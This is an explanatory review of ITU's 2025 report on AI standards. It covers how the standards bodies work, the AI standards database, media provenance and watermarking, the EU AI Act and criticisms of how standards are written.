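# The ITU report "AI Standards for Global Impact: From Governance to Action" (2025)

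## What the report is and who produced it

*AI Standards for Global Impact: From Governance to Action* (2025) is a report by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. Part of ITU's work is writing technical standards, which are agreed documents that set out definitions, requirements or methods. In July 2025 it ran the AI for Good Global Summit, a four-day event in Geneva on the uses of artificial intelligence. A large share of the programme was about standards for AI, and the report is the written record of that part.

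The report resembles conference proceedings more than a study and contains no original experiments. Its 22 chapters fall into four parts. Part 1 covers the main stage and the roundtable: the launch of a database of AI standards, a panel with the heads of several standards bodies, a closed-door discussion of governance, and many keynotes. Part 2 takes up about half of the 152 numbered pages and gives one chapter to each of thirteen workshops, on topics as different as software testing and disaster relief. Part 3 has three chapters on what ITU calls frontier technologies (virtual worlds, brain-computer interfaces, and AI that acts through robots). Part 4 is a single chapter on quantum technology, which ITU included because 2025 was the International Year of Quantum.

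The length of a section in the ITU report is a poor guide to its importance. The report has 26 pages of acknowledgements but only two on the database, which is arguably the summit's most concrete product.

Those acknowledgements are the closest thing to a list of authors. Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU's Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (the secretariat for its standards work), signs the foreword. The rest is unsigned, and neither the front matter nor the imprint names an author or editor. "The organizers" thank the speakers at each session by name, but the report seldom identifies who made a given point. The opening panel is an exception, where the report quotes each of six named panellists. In the summary of the governance roundtable, which brought together 100 people from governments, standards bodies and companies, nearly every point is attributed to "participants".

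ITU also says in a disclaimer that the opinions, findings and conclusions "do not necessarily reflect the views of ITU or its membership". It declines to endorse any company mentioned in the text, which matters because the speakers include people from Amazon Web Services, Huawei and Ant Group, and it leaves responsibility for interpretation with the reader. Such disclaimers are routine in UN publishing, but this one means it would be wrong to introduce most of the report's contents with "ITU recommends" or "ITU's members agree". The strongest accurate wording is usually "speakers at an ITU workshop thought".

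### The date, and a second report

ITU gives only the year of publication, both on the report's last page ("Geneva, 2025") and in its catalogue. The report almost certainly came out after the summit's closing day, 11 July, because it describes that day as a past event. In a press release that day, ITU (2025) announced the database and two papers by the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration (AMAS) on telling authentic media from fakes, but did not list the report.

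The best estimate of the report's date is September 2025. ITU probably finished the text in late summer, since in the quantum chapter it promises a promotional tour that "will kick off in September", and the executive summary refers to a standards summit in Korea on 2 and 3 December as a future event. The Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, lists a different ITU publication, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), under the date 22 September 2025, but describes it with a passage from Onoe's foreword to the standards report. Oxford's AI Governance Initiative lists the same title with the same wrong description, dated 7 October. If the entries went up on those dates, the foreword was in circulation by 22 September. Around late October, the homepage of the standardization bureau, ITU's *TSB Director's Corner*, was advertising "new reports" from the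 summit.

The Oxford entries will mislead anyone who searches for either book. The annual governance report opens with a foreword by ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin. According to ITU's table of contents, its first part is a white paper on themes such as AI agents, the labour market and international coordination. The second part covers the AI Governance Dialogue, a meeting of ministers and other officials that ITU convened on 10 July, the day before the main standards sessions. One theme in the white paper is AI standards, which may have contributed to the cataloguers' confusion.

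Okonji (2025) also mixed them up in *Annual Governance Report Harps on Steering the Future of AI*, a story in the Nigerian newspaper THISDAY on 25 September. The story announced the governance report but credited it with the outcomes of the standards sessions. It also credited the governance report with a review of how people measure AI's environmental impact, in words that match the title of a third ITU publication, *Measuring what matters*. A passing reference to "ITU's 2025 report on AI" could therefore mean any of three documents.

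### How five bodies make a standard

A standard may be a vocabulary, a set of requirements or a procedure for running a test, and one standard often builds on another. The quantum chapter gives an example from ITU's own standards, which are called ITU-T Recommendations. Recommendation Y.3800 defines the terms and architecture for networks that distribute encryption keys by quantum means. Recommendation X.1710 builds on it by setting out the threats to such networks and the security they need.

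Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or a contract requires it. *Standards for AI Governance*, a publication of the Centre for the Governance of AI, nevertheless argues that international standards from nongovernmental organisations can influence governments, international institutions and companies, though most policy analysts pay them little attention. ITU adds that common requirements spare a company from meeting a different set in each country. The five organisations that supply the database launched at the summit use quite different procedures to produce international standards. They differ in who may take part, who decides, how long the process takes and whether the public can read the resulting standards for free.

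ITU is the only one of the five in which governments are members. It has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, such as companies and universities, that pay a fee. Members send written proposals to a study group, a standing committee for one area of technology, where they debate and revise the text. This can take a year or several. Most technical texts are then open for comments for four weeks and become Recommendations if no one raises a substantive issue. Texts that touch on regulation or policy go through a slower process in which governments make the final decision, and an objection from one government can stop the text. Nearly all Recommendations are free to download.

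In the foreword, Onoe assures readers that ITU hears all participants and that every step of this procedure needs consensus. That is a fair account of the rules, but he runs the secretariat, and the foreword ends by inviting readers to join. Consensus among those present is also weak evidence of what those who could not afford the fee or spare the staff time think.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work through countries instead. Each has one member per country, usually the national standards institute or a committee attached to it. Companies cannot join, but they can get their engineers onto a drafting group through the national member. The national members vote on finished drafts. At ISO's main ballot, a draft passes if two thirds of the countries active on the committee vote for it and no more than a quarter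 of all votes cast are against it. A standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, so references to them often lead to a purchase page.

ISO and IEC share a committee on AI, SC 42, which they set up in 2017 under their joint committee for information technology. Its best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which specifies how an organisation should manage the AI systems it builds or uses. The standard covers management processes, so a company can meet it without any particular model having passed a specific test.

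The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association. Many of its projects are open to individuals, who don't need backing from a government or national institute, while others admit only organisations. A working group writes the draft, and a separate pool of voters decides whether to approve it. At least 75% of the pool must return a ballot, and 75% of those voting yes or no must vote yes. A standards board then checks that the working group followed the rules. A project must finish within four years unless the board extends it. IEEE sells most of its standards but provides some of those on AI ethics for free.

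The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet, has no membership and no formal vote. Anyone can join a mailing list and argue. The chairs of a working group judge whether the group has reached "rough consensus", which means, more or less, that it has dealt with the serious objections even if some people remain unhappy. A steering group then reviews the text. The process has no fixed timetable and often takes several years. Everything the IETF publishes is free.

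The European Union's AI Act went from proposal to entry into force in a little over three years, about as long as an ordinary ISO standard takes. ITU's *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all* therefore overstates the advantage of standards when it argues, as standards bodies often do, that legal frameworks change slowly while standards can keep up with private innovation. The panellists in Geneva seem to have known that standards can be slow, since they asked for faster work on AI standards and closer cooperation between standards bodies to achieve it.

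Even the size of ITU's own output depends on how one counts. In the same article, ITU reported 120 published AI standards and 130 under development. By December 2025, the ITU Secretary-General's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025) put the total, published or in development, at over 470, and credited a single study group with more than 150 published AI-related Recommendations. Some of the growth may be real, but a jump that large looks more like the result of a broader definition of "AI standard".

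### From the Global Digital Compact to Geneva

Five bodies write standards under five sets of rules, so they risk duplicating each other's work. At the Geneva panel, Paul Gaskell of the British government said coordination should prevent duplication and fragmentation. ITU, ISO and IEC already had a partnership for this, the World Standards Cooperation, and the United Nations pushed for its use on AI.

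In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy within the broader Pact for the Future. According to ITU, articles 58 to 60 of the Compact proposed an "AI Standards Exchange" through which standards bodies would share information. The response came in October at ITU's World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly in New Delhi, which sets the direction of ITU's standards work for the next four years (ITU, 2024). The assembly adopted a resolution on AI. Alongside the assembly, the three partners held the first International AI Standards Summit, where they proposed to have a database of AI standards ready by 2025.

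They met that deadline. The following May, the standardization bureau sent its advisory group an outline of the coming events, titled *AI for Good Summit 2025* (ITU, 2025). ITU and its partners unveiled the database on 11 July, the summit's closing day (ITU, 2025).

ITU uses the word "exchange" for several things, which causes some confusion. It can mean the mechanism that ITU finds in the Compact, the database, or an event called the "International AI Standards Exchange". In the report's executive summary, the event is a single day, 11 July, which ITU organised with ISO and IEC, and the workshops of 8 to 11 July support it. The May outline uses the same name for all four days of standards events, and Onoe calls it a "track" in the foreword. The report covers the whole track.

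The report puts attendance at the summit at more than 11,000 delegates from 170 countries. The press release of 11 July gives over 11,000 participants from 169 countries, but ITU's count there also included a second UN conference in the same building. Neither figure shows how many people attended the standards sessions.

The 2025 report records one meeting in a series that has continued. ITU, ISO and IEC held their second AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025, and in May 2026 ITU issued a circular, *International AI Standards Track during the AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026), about that summer's programme. ITU's *Reports and Publications* page now lists another volume on AI standards, *From principles to practice*.

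### The material inside

The report has no single author or method, so readers have to judge each part separately. The description of the database and the survey by AMAS of existing standards for media authenticity are inventory and review. Their claims are the easiest to check, since another person can open the catalogue and count the entries.

Much of the rest is expert opinion from the keynotes, the panel and the governance roundtable. It is decent evidence of what senior people in the field were willing to say in public in July 2025, but much weaker evidence that they were right, and the organisers chose who spoke. The first chapter is also expert opinion. In it, ITU credits AI standards with trust, innovation, market access and lower risk, but cites no studies to support these claims.

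The workshop chapters combine findings, meaning points the organisers took from a discussion, with case reports of AI systems used in hospitals, farms, networks and vehicles. A case report can establish that someone built and used a system, but whether it also shows that the system worked better than what it replaced depends on what the speaker measured.

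## Inventories of AI standards and of rules on authentic media

The AI Standards Exchange Database catalogues AI standards in general. AMAS, the collaboration on media authenticity, produced a much smaller survey of standards in its own field and a policy paper on the related laws. An inventory of this kind can show that a standard exists, who wrote it and whether it is finished, and a careful reader can find overlaps and gaps by comparing entries. Other evidence is needed to establish whether a standard is good, whether anyone uses it and whether using it helps.

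### The database

At launch the database covered more than 700 documents from its five contributing bodies, some in force and some still in draft. ITU sorts them into seven types: international standards, national standards, technical reports, technical specifications, technical papers, guides and other publications. The contributors all write for international use, so the national standards category is probably meant for bodies that join later. Those bodies can submit entries through an online form.

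Each record in the database links to a page where the reader can download the document or find out how to buy it, since the database doesn't store the documents themselves. The other fields fall into three groups. The first gives general information, namely the title, issuing body, committee, abstract, type, date and status. The second describes AI use and includes the industry, the application area, any known use cases and the "human-AI activity", meaning the human activity that the AI system automates. The third covers other details, such as whether open-source code exists.

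ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on how an organisation should manage its AI systems, shows where these fields work and where they strain. Filled in from the standard itself, a record would look roughly like this:

| Field | Entry for ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|
| Title | Information technology, Artificial intelligence, Management system |
| Body and committee | ISO and IEC, joint subcommittee SC 42 |
| Type and status | International standard, in force |
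| Date | December 2023 |
| Link | A sales page |
| Industry | Any |
| Human-AI activity | None fits well |
| Application area | Governance and risk management |
| Open-source code | None |

The general fields are easy to fill in, but the fields on use, such as industry and activity, would better suit a standard for software that reads X-rays, which could be listed under healthcare and diagnosis. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to adopt an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own work and correct any problems it finds. None of that automates a human task, so a user who filters by activity could miss one of the best-known AI standards. An outside auditor can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but the record has no field for how many companies are certified or whether they have fewer accidents.

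The records also need updating, because drafts become standards and old standards lapse. ITU promised a coordination committee of the contributing bodies to oversee the content and the choice of fields, but at launch the committee was still only planned. The figure of 700 also dates from the launch, and ITU's own later count of 470 would account for two thirds of it.

### The survey of media standards

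AMAS brings together the three partners of the World Standards Cooperation, companies such as Microsoft, the human rights group WITNESS, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry alliance that writes its own specification. One AMAS vice-chair works for Adobe, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, and another convenes the group behind the JPEG image format. The participants know the field very well, but the work they are surveying includes their own.

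The Japanese Standards Association's *Technical Report on AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards* is a bilingual edition of AMAS's technical paper. The paper sorts standards into five clusters:

- Content provenance: records of where a file came from and how it changed, such as C2PA's Content Credentials.
- Trust and authenticity: methods for showing that content is genuine and free of tampering, such as a draft ITU framework for signing video, H.MMAUTH.
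- Asset identifiers: unique codes for tracking a file, such as the International Standard Content Code.
- Rights declarations: statements of who may use a file and how, including ways to opt out of AI training.
- Watermarking: marks inside the content itself that software can detect.

In chapter 5 of its summit report, ITU writes that the paper has six categories but names only these five. The sixth is probably "Other", a column in the paper's tables that holds three entries that fit nowhere else.

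ITU also puts the number of standards at "over 35", but the paper has 34 numbered entries. In mid-2025, AMAS listed 21 of them as published, 12 as in progress or just begun, and one as a temporary document. One of the 21 is a 2012 review article about watermarks in medical images, which isn't a standard. The paper credits it to the US National Institutes of Health, apparently because that agency runs the archive that hosts it.

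The summaries also need careful reading. Eight of the 34 end with the claim that content "can be easily identified and retrieved". The claim fits an identifier code but not an IEEE draft on testing how well watermarks survive damage. The entry for robots.txt, a file listing pages that a website's owner wants automated crawlers to avoid, suggests that the file helps keep crawlers out, but they can ignore it.

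The survey is more useful for finding overlaps. Content Credentials appear twice, once as C2PA's published specification and once as ISO 22144, the draft that would make the specification an ISO standard. Part 1 of JPEG Trust, an ISO/IEC standard published in 2025, touches on all five clusters. Four entries are ways for website owners or creators to tell crawlers or AI developers to leave their content alone, so a developer can honour one and overlook the others.

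AMAS says it wanted to identify gaps, but its conclusion mostly calls for harmonising overlapping standards, and readers have to look for the gaps in the tables. One of the larger gaps is in testing. The IEEE draft on watermark robustness and H.VADS, an ITU draft on how to assess services that detect fake video, were both unfinished. The one finished document on evaluating watermarks and similar techniques dates from 2004, long before deepfakes. A missing entry is only weak evidence of a real gap, though, because AMAS reviewed the standards it knew about and describes no systematic search.

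The two inventories are also poorly matched. Fourteen of the 34 entries come from outside the five bodies that supplied the database at launch. One of the fourteen is C2PA's specification, so anyone who relied on the database alone would have missed the original version of Content Credentials.

### How a signed provenance record works

A Content Credential is a signed statement attached to a media file. Suppose a press photographer has a camera that supports it:

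1. The camera writes a short statement with the time, the device and perhaps the place.
2. It computes a hash of the image, a short code that comes out completely different if even one pixel changes, and adds the hash to the statement.
3. It signs the statement with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera.
4. The newspaper's editing software crops the picture and adds its own signed statement, which describes the crop and refers back to the camera's.
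5. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signatures with the matching public keys.

The reader's software has to get those public keys, or proof of who owns them, from a source it already trusts. Otherwise a forger could sign a fake and supply a matching key. In ITU's draft for video, as the Japanese Standards Association's edition explains, the key comes from an independent source such as a third-party trust centre.

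JPEG Trust adds a way to decide what to do with the result. Users list the conditions they care about in a "trust profile", and software checks the file against it. A newsroom might require a known camera and an unbroken edit history, while someone looking at a friend's holiday photos might require nothing.

The most common failure is probably that a picture loses its provenance record. This happens when someone takes a screenshot, which creates a new file without the record, or when a website strips metadata from uploads. Most genuine pictures have no record either, so a missing one is poor evidence of a fake. Theft of a private key is rarer but worse, because the thief can produce false records that pass every check.

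A valid record can mislead as well. It shows that the holder of a key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the scene was real. For example, a camera pointed at a screen will sign a photograph of a deepfake. Records are more useful against genuine pictures with false captions. If someone presents an old photograph of a flood as this morning's news, a signed date shows that it is older, provided the record has survived.

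C2PA addresses the loss of a file's record with Durable Content Credentials. Buttle and Parokkil (2025) explain in *Building Trust in Multimedia Authenticity Through International Standards* that these supplement the record with a watermark in the file and a fingerprint, a compact description of how the content looks or sounds. If the record is lost, a service can use either one to find a stored copy.

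### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot. The simplest textbook version uses a secret pattern *w* with one value, +1 or −1, chosen at random for each pixel. To mark an image, software adds a small multiple of the pattern to the brightness of the pixels:

marked pixel = original pixel + *a* × *w*

To look for the mark, a detector subtracts the average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its value in the secret pattern, and averages the results over all *n* pixels. This average is near zero for an unmarked image, because the positive and negative terms cancel, and near *a* for a marked one.

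In an image of a million pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, a mark with *a* = 1 changes the brightness too little to see. Without a mark, the detector's average has a standard deviation of 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05. With a mark, the average is about 1, which is 20 standard deviations from zero and can hardly be chance.

Cropping or rotating the image can defeat the mark because it shifts the pixels out of line with the pattern. The average then drops back towards zero unless the detector searches for the right alignment. Heavy compression removes faint detail, which is where the mark is. A larger *a* makes the mark harder to destroy but easier to see.

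The watermark's pattern also has to stay secret, because anyone who learns it can remove it from a fake or add it to a real photograph to make the photograph look AI-generated. For the public to check images, many people need access to a detector, but anyone with a detector can also use it to test whether they have removed the watermark. Newer systems train neural networks to add and detect the watermark, but they have much the same problems. Watermarking also doesn't help with videos from generators whose makers never added a watermark.

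### Prevent, detect, respond

Buttle and Parokkil wrote AMAS's policy paper mainly for regulators. The paper urges governments to build on international standards, as one would expect given that Parokkil works for ISO, which led this part of AMAS's work. According to its disclaimer, the paper went through no formal approval and its views are the authors' own.

According to ITU, the paper followed a study of regulation, policy and practice in 60 countries. The paper's main text doesn't describe the study's method or list the countries. Its overview of national laws names eleven countries, and also covers the EU and some regional agreements. It lists the United Kingdom under the Americas. Until someone publishes the underlying material, the 60-country figure is best read as ITU's description of the background work.

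The paper's main proposal is Prevent-Detect-Respond, a framework that sorts measures by when they apply. Buttle and Parokkil write that governments are increasingly adopting it for media, but their examples come from privacy law and cybersecurity. One of the scams in their annex is a good test case for the framework. It used a Facebook deepfake of the British financial adviser Martin Lewis, alongside Elon Musk, to promote a nonexistent bitcoin scheme.

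Prevention covers labels, watermarks, provenance records, risk assessment and public education. A law could require the company behind the video generator to mark its output, but a scammer can pick a generator that adds no mark. Lewis could sign his genuine videos, but that would help only viewers who know to check for a signature. Risk assessment looks more promising here, since a platform could decide in advance to check financial adverts featuring celebrities more closely.

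Detection means finding the video once it is online. Facebook could run software that looks for signs of AI generation, though according to the paper such tools lead to a "back and forth war" with people trying to evade them. The paper also reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, plans to use facial recognition against fake celebrity adverts. Meta would then only have to recognise Lewis and find out whether he agreed to appear, without proving that the video is synthetic.

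At AMAS's workshop in Geneva, TikTok said that automated tools accounted for more than 80% of the violent videos it removed in 2024. This figure doesn't show how well the tools detect deepfakes, or how many videos they missed or took down by mistake.

Response covers penalties, bans and ways to contest a decision. Meta could delete the advert and close the account, a regulator could impose a fine, and an advertiser could appeal if Meta had removed a genuine video by mistake. By then some viewers may have sent money abroad, and the authors point out that national enforcement has to deal with a global problem.

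Buttle and Parokkil argue that the framework is only as effective as the standards and checks behind it. This is plausible for prevention, the purpose of most of the standards they list, but much less plausible for response, which depends on courts, police and platform staff.

Live calls are even harder to authenticate. The survey cites an employee who sent $39 million to fraudsters after a deepfake video call, though police in Hong Kong, where it happened, put the loss at HK$200 million, or about US$25 million. The employee had no file to inspect, so phoning a known number would have helped more than any of the media standards in the survey.

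The paper sets out a sequence of seven tools for regulators who want to apply the framework. Regulators start with a checklist of basic questions, such as which content a rule covers, whether it is mandatory and who will enforce it. Next they draw up a Prevent-Detect-Respond plan for a particular situation, such as an election or a natural disaster. They then use an options matrix, colour-coded by level of assurance, to choose standards that match the main risks. The other tools are a long checklist for judging whether content is authentic, a short one for people with little time, a checklist on watermarks, and a technical guide.

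The matrix rests on the doubtful rule that the more standards and guidance a regulator combines, the higher the assurance. Two standards that both store their information in a file's metadata fail together when someone takes a screenshot. Combining a metadata standard with a watermark protects against more kinds of failure than combining two metadata standards.

The overlap between the lists of standards compiled by AMAS's technical and policy teams is also described as "strong cross-domain consensus". Both teams belong to the same collaboration, so their agreement is weak evidence of consensus. They also disagree in places. An overview of copy protection for digital books is listed under rights declarations in the technical paper and under watermarking in the policy paper.

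### Labelling rules in 2025 and 2026

In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, with exceptions for minor edits and some police work. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this requirement. Its preamble mentions watermarks, metadata and fingerprints, but the Act doesn't prescribe a single technique, so standards can supply the detail. Buttle and Parokkil worry that the Act, though it requires disclosure of deepfakes, doesn't explicitly class deceptive ones as high-risk.

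The overview of rules on authentic media was soon out of date. For China, it lists rules from 2023 that require platforms to label synthetic media. Broader Chinese rules took effect on 1 September 2025, less than two months after the summit. They require visible labels in many cases and hidden labels in the file's metadata.

The American entries in the report's timeline of ethical and legal frameworks had problems from the start. They include a California bill on provenance, AB 3211, that never became law, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had revoked in January 2025. The timeline leaves out the AI Transparency Act, which California passed in 2024. The act requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio and to offer a free tool for detecting them. Legislators later delayed its start from January to August 2026.

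These laws rely on the same techniques as the voluntary standards and have the same weaknesses. For example, a screenshot that removes a Content Credential also removes the metadata label that Chinese law requires.

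## Expert opinion on how standards connect to law

The EU's AI Act leaves the technique for marking AI-generated content to engineers, and ITU wants a similar division of labour across AI policy. In its introduction to the Geneva roundtable, ITU says that governance frameworks and technical standards "too often evolve in parallel rather than in partnership". Governments agree on principles such as transparency and standards bodies write specifications, but the specifications may not match the principles.

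Standards could close this gap by turning principles into requirements that companies can carry out and auditors can check. If a government requires transparency, for example, a standard can specify what developers should disclose, to whom and in what form. How much the public should get to know is a political choice, and the opening panel's term for the process, "translation", makes that easy to overlook.

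Beena Ammanath, who leads Deloitte's AI institute, compared standards to "seat belts and speed limits". The law requires carmakers to fit seat belts, and police can fine drivers for speeding, but AI standards are voluntary by default.

### The roundtable's five questions

Executives from the telecoms group e&, Amazon Web Services and Huawei gave the opening talks. The 100 participants then discussed five questions. ITU's notes list several points under most questions, and the points overlap so much that they probably come from separate tables. ITU reports no votes, so "participants highlighted" could mean one person or the whole room. The notes show only that someone raised a point and that the organisers thought it worth recording. Doubts about standards deserve a little more weight than praise, because the hosts were standards bodies and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the doubts.

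The first question was how standards can help turn AI principles into legal compliance. Participants wanted regulators to join the drafting early, and they wanted clear definitions across the AI Act, the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and US state laws. Some were sceptical and cited cookie consent as a case where business practice differed from what legislators had hoped for. The law was meant to give people a real choice about online tracking, but websites responded with banners that people could click away.

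The more serious doubt was about explainability, the principle that people should be able to learn why an AI system produced a given result. Participants noted that the technology can't yet provide this and asked how a standard could address the problem. It is hard to see how one could. With a simple credit-scoring formula, a standard can require the lender to list the factors that lowered an applicant's score, but researchers have no dependable way to find the full reasons for a large language model's answer. A standard for such models would have to require something developers can't yet do or accept something weaker as explainability, such as a description of the training data.

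The second question was which risks standards should address first. The answers included misinformation, data security, unreliable output, self-driving cars, intellectual property, critical infrastructure, cybercrime and social networks, which is too long a list to set priorities. ITU adds that AI tools "validated" the concern about misinformation, which is barely evidence. Participants conceded that standards cannot deal with the sources of misinformation. They also observed that standards often grow out of industry's needs, which may be the most useful remark in the notes. Companies gain from a shared file format because it lets their products work together, but they have much less reason to agree on a test that their own products might fail.

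The third question was how AI systems can work together across borders without weakening each country's right to regulate. Some participants favoured voluntary frameworks and mainly technical standards. Others wanted transnational governance rooted in texts such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. ITU lists these views together, but they conflict. A government that censors its citizens could accept a data exchange format as readily as any other government, but not a standard that upholds the Declaration's right to free expression.

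Participants answered the fourth question, on inclusion, by describing standards as "equity enablers". Their most concrete proposal was for common interfaces between large AI platforms and small companies or researchers. These would help because a small company that can connect to any platform in the same way can switch suppliers cheaply. Participants also hoped that standards would promote fairness, but whoever writes a fairness standard must first choose a definition, because definitions can conflict. If two groups repay loans at different rates, an imperfect credit score generally can't indicate the same risk of default for both groups and also have equal error rates.

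Participants gave their least detailed answer to the fifth question, on who should do what. They listed the usual parties, from governments to users, and acknowledged that these parties have conflicting interests and that some struggle to engage in complex technical discussions. They asked for clear roles, but ITU's notes don't contain any role assignments.

### Kerry's ranking

Cameron Kerry, a visiting fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, gave the keynote closest to the roundtable's theme. Kerry argued that nobody can predict how AI will advance, so governance has to be adaptive and spread across many institutions. Kerry's model was internet governance, particularly ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates domain names. In Kerry's view, standards bodies supply the tools for measuring AI systems, and common standards help countries with different laws cooperate.

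According to ITU's summary, the keynote also described standards as the "number one priority" for global AI collaboration, ahead of ethical alignment, safety, and research and development. The summary gives no source for this ranking and doesn't identify who made it, how many people they asked or what the other options were. Kerry helps run a series of international dialogues on AI cooperation, so the ranking may come from a poll at one of those meetings, but that is a guess. The categories also overlap, because much of the work on standards is about safety.

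### How a voluntary standard gains force

The AI Act's heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. For a company that sells such software, the route from standard to law has five steps:

1. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, among other things, but gives no number.
2. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write standards that fill in the requirements.
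3. A joint committee drafts the standards, and national standards institutes vote on them.
4. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
5. If the company follows a cited standard, regulators presume that its software meets the requirements which that standard covers.

Lawyers call the last step a presumption of conformity, and standards written for this purpose "harmonised standards". Regulators can still rebut the presumption with evidence. The company may ignore the standard, but it must then show that it complies in some other way. The incentive to follow the standards is stronger for biometric systems such as facial recognition, because a provider can assess its own system only if it has fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must assess it.

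Under World Trade Organization rules on technical barriers to trade, governments must base product regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's aim. In 2002 Peru won a case against an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. Peru relied on a voluntary international food standard that let sellers use the name for other species with a qualifier such as "Pacific". A government could similarly use an AI standard to challenge another government's rules on toys or medical devices that contain AI, but the trade rules cover goods and probably don't apply to a chatbot sold as an online service.

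Buyers can also make a standard binding without legislation. A hospital might accept bids only from suppliers with a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI, and write the same condition into the contract. Independent auditors, not ISO, issue the certificates. Accreditation bodies check the auditors against a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which ISO and IEC published in July 2025. The certificate would cover only the supplier's processes, not the accuracy of its software.

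### The EU's late standards

The EU is the best test of ITU's argument because its AI Act relies heavily on standards. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their first public consultation on a draft, which covered quality management, began at the end of October 2025, about nine months before most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start.

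That month the two bodies also adopted emergency measures. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its first national vote could skip the second. The bodies aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Its stated reasons included the lack of harmonised standards, missing guidance, and member states that had not yet appointed the necessary authorities. The proposal tied the start date to the availability of standards and other support, with a final deadline in case these were not ready. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 set fixed dates instead. Duties for systems in listed areas such as recruitment now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys, start on 2 August 2028.

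The delay in the standards may not have been the deciding reason for the postponement. Days before the Geneva summit, the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause for their own reasons. Still, the case supports ITU's view that law and standards depend on each other. It also shows a drawback of that dependence, since job applicants in the EU will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

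ISO/IEC 42001 was already available, but the European committee wrote its own quality management standard to match the requirements of the EU AI Act. ITU's Recommendations can't serve directly as harmonised standards under EU law, because only three European organisations can produce those. One of them would first have to adopt ITU's text.

### Objections and replies

The criticism that standards bodies accept most readily is that they are slow. At a Geneva panel on telecoms, speakers contrasted the ten-year cycle of mobile phone standards with the pace of AI and asked for a continuous process. The opening panel proposed closer collaboration between standards bodies, which may avoid some duplicated work, but much of the time is spent reaching consensus. CEN and CENELEC saved time by removing a vote, which gives critics one fewer chance to object. It may be better to choose subjects that change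 slowly, such as how to document a test, and leave the fast-changing details for later.

Critics also complain that companies write the rules for themselves. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, more than half the members of the European AI committee in early 2025 came from companies or consultancies. Defenders reply that the engineers who understand the technology mostly work for companies, and that national institutes, not companies, cast the votes. In the EU, the Commission also checks the resulting standards. These are reasonable safeguards against openly self-serving standards, but they do less to prevent vague ones, which may suit companies just as well and are harder for outsiders to challenge.

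Poorer countries and civil society groups have the opposite problem, since they often can't attend the meetings where standards are written. The telecoms panel warned of a growing AI divide between operators in advanced markets and those in regions such as Africa. ITU usually responds with training and open membership. The EU goes further and pays consumer, environmental and trade union groups to take part in European standards work, though they have no vote. Funding travel and staff seems a more direct remedy than open membership.

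The US government objected to the institutions themselves in its AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, twelve days after the summit closed. It named ITU among the international bodies that had proposed AI governance frameworks, and said that too many of these efforts promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The last point has some basis, as Chinese companies had brought proposals on facial recognition to ITU. In the plan, the government told officials to use their position in such bodies to argue for American views, and did not propose withdrawing. Withdrawal would probably increase China's influence, because influence in a standards body goes largely to those who submit drafts.

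The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, raised a narrower concern in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). It opposed any expansion of ITU's authority over internet governance and internet standards, which it thinks existing organisations handle well. The paper isn't mainly about AI, but its objection points to a tension in Kerry's keynote, which praised ICANN's distributed model and also called ITU a key player in AI standards. Governments participate in ICANN alongside engineers, companies and civil society, but they are the members of ITU and make its final decisions.

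### From Seoul to Doha

ITU, ISO and IEC addressed some of these complaints at their standards summit in Seoul in December 2025. In a non-binding joint statement, they promised to consider social effects and human rights, widen participation and build skills.

The AI for Good Global Commission first met at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2026. ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* describes it as a group of global leaders who will engage with technical, socio-economic and policy questions. Its co-chairs are Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and the head of the software company Salesforce, Marc Benioff. ITU reports that members at the meeting called for urgent action on trust and equal access. *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission*, published by Compare the Cloud, lists the chief executives of Accenture, Qualcomm and Vodafone among those who joined.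 The commission may win attention for ITU's work, but having Benioff as co-chair will do little to calm fears of corporate influence.

The larger dispute was over what ITU may do about AI at all. ITU's basic mandate on AI is *Resolution 214*, which its highest authority, the four-yearly Plenipotentiary Conference of member states, adopted in Bucharest in 2022. In CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, the consultant Anthony Rutkowski recalls that the text grew out of proposals from European governments and from the United States and Canada. Four years later, the United States wanted to rewrite it.

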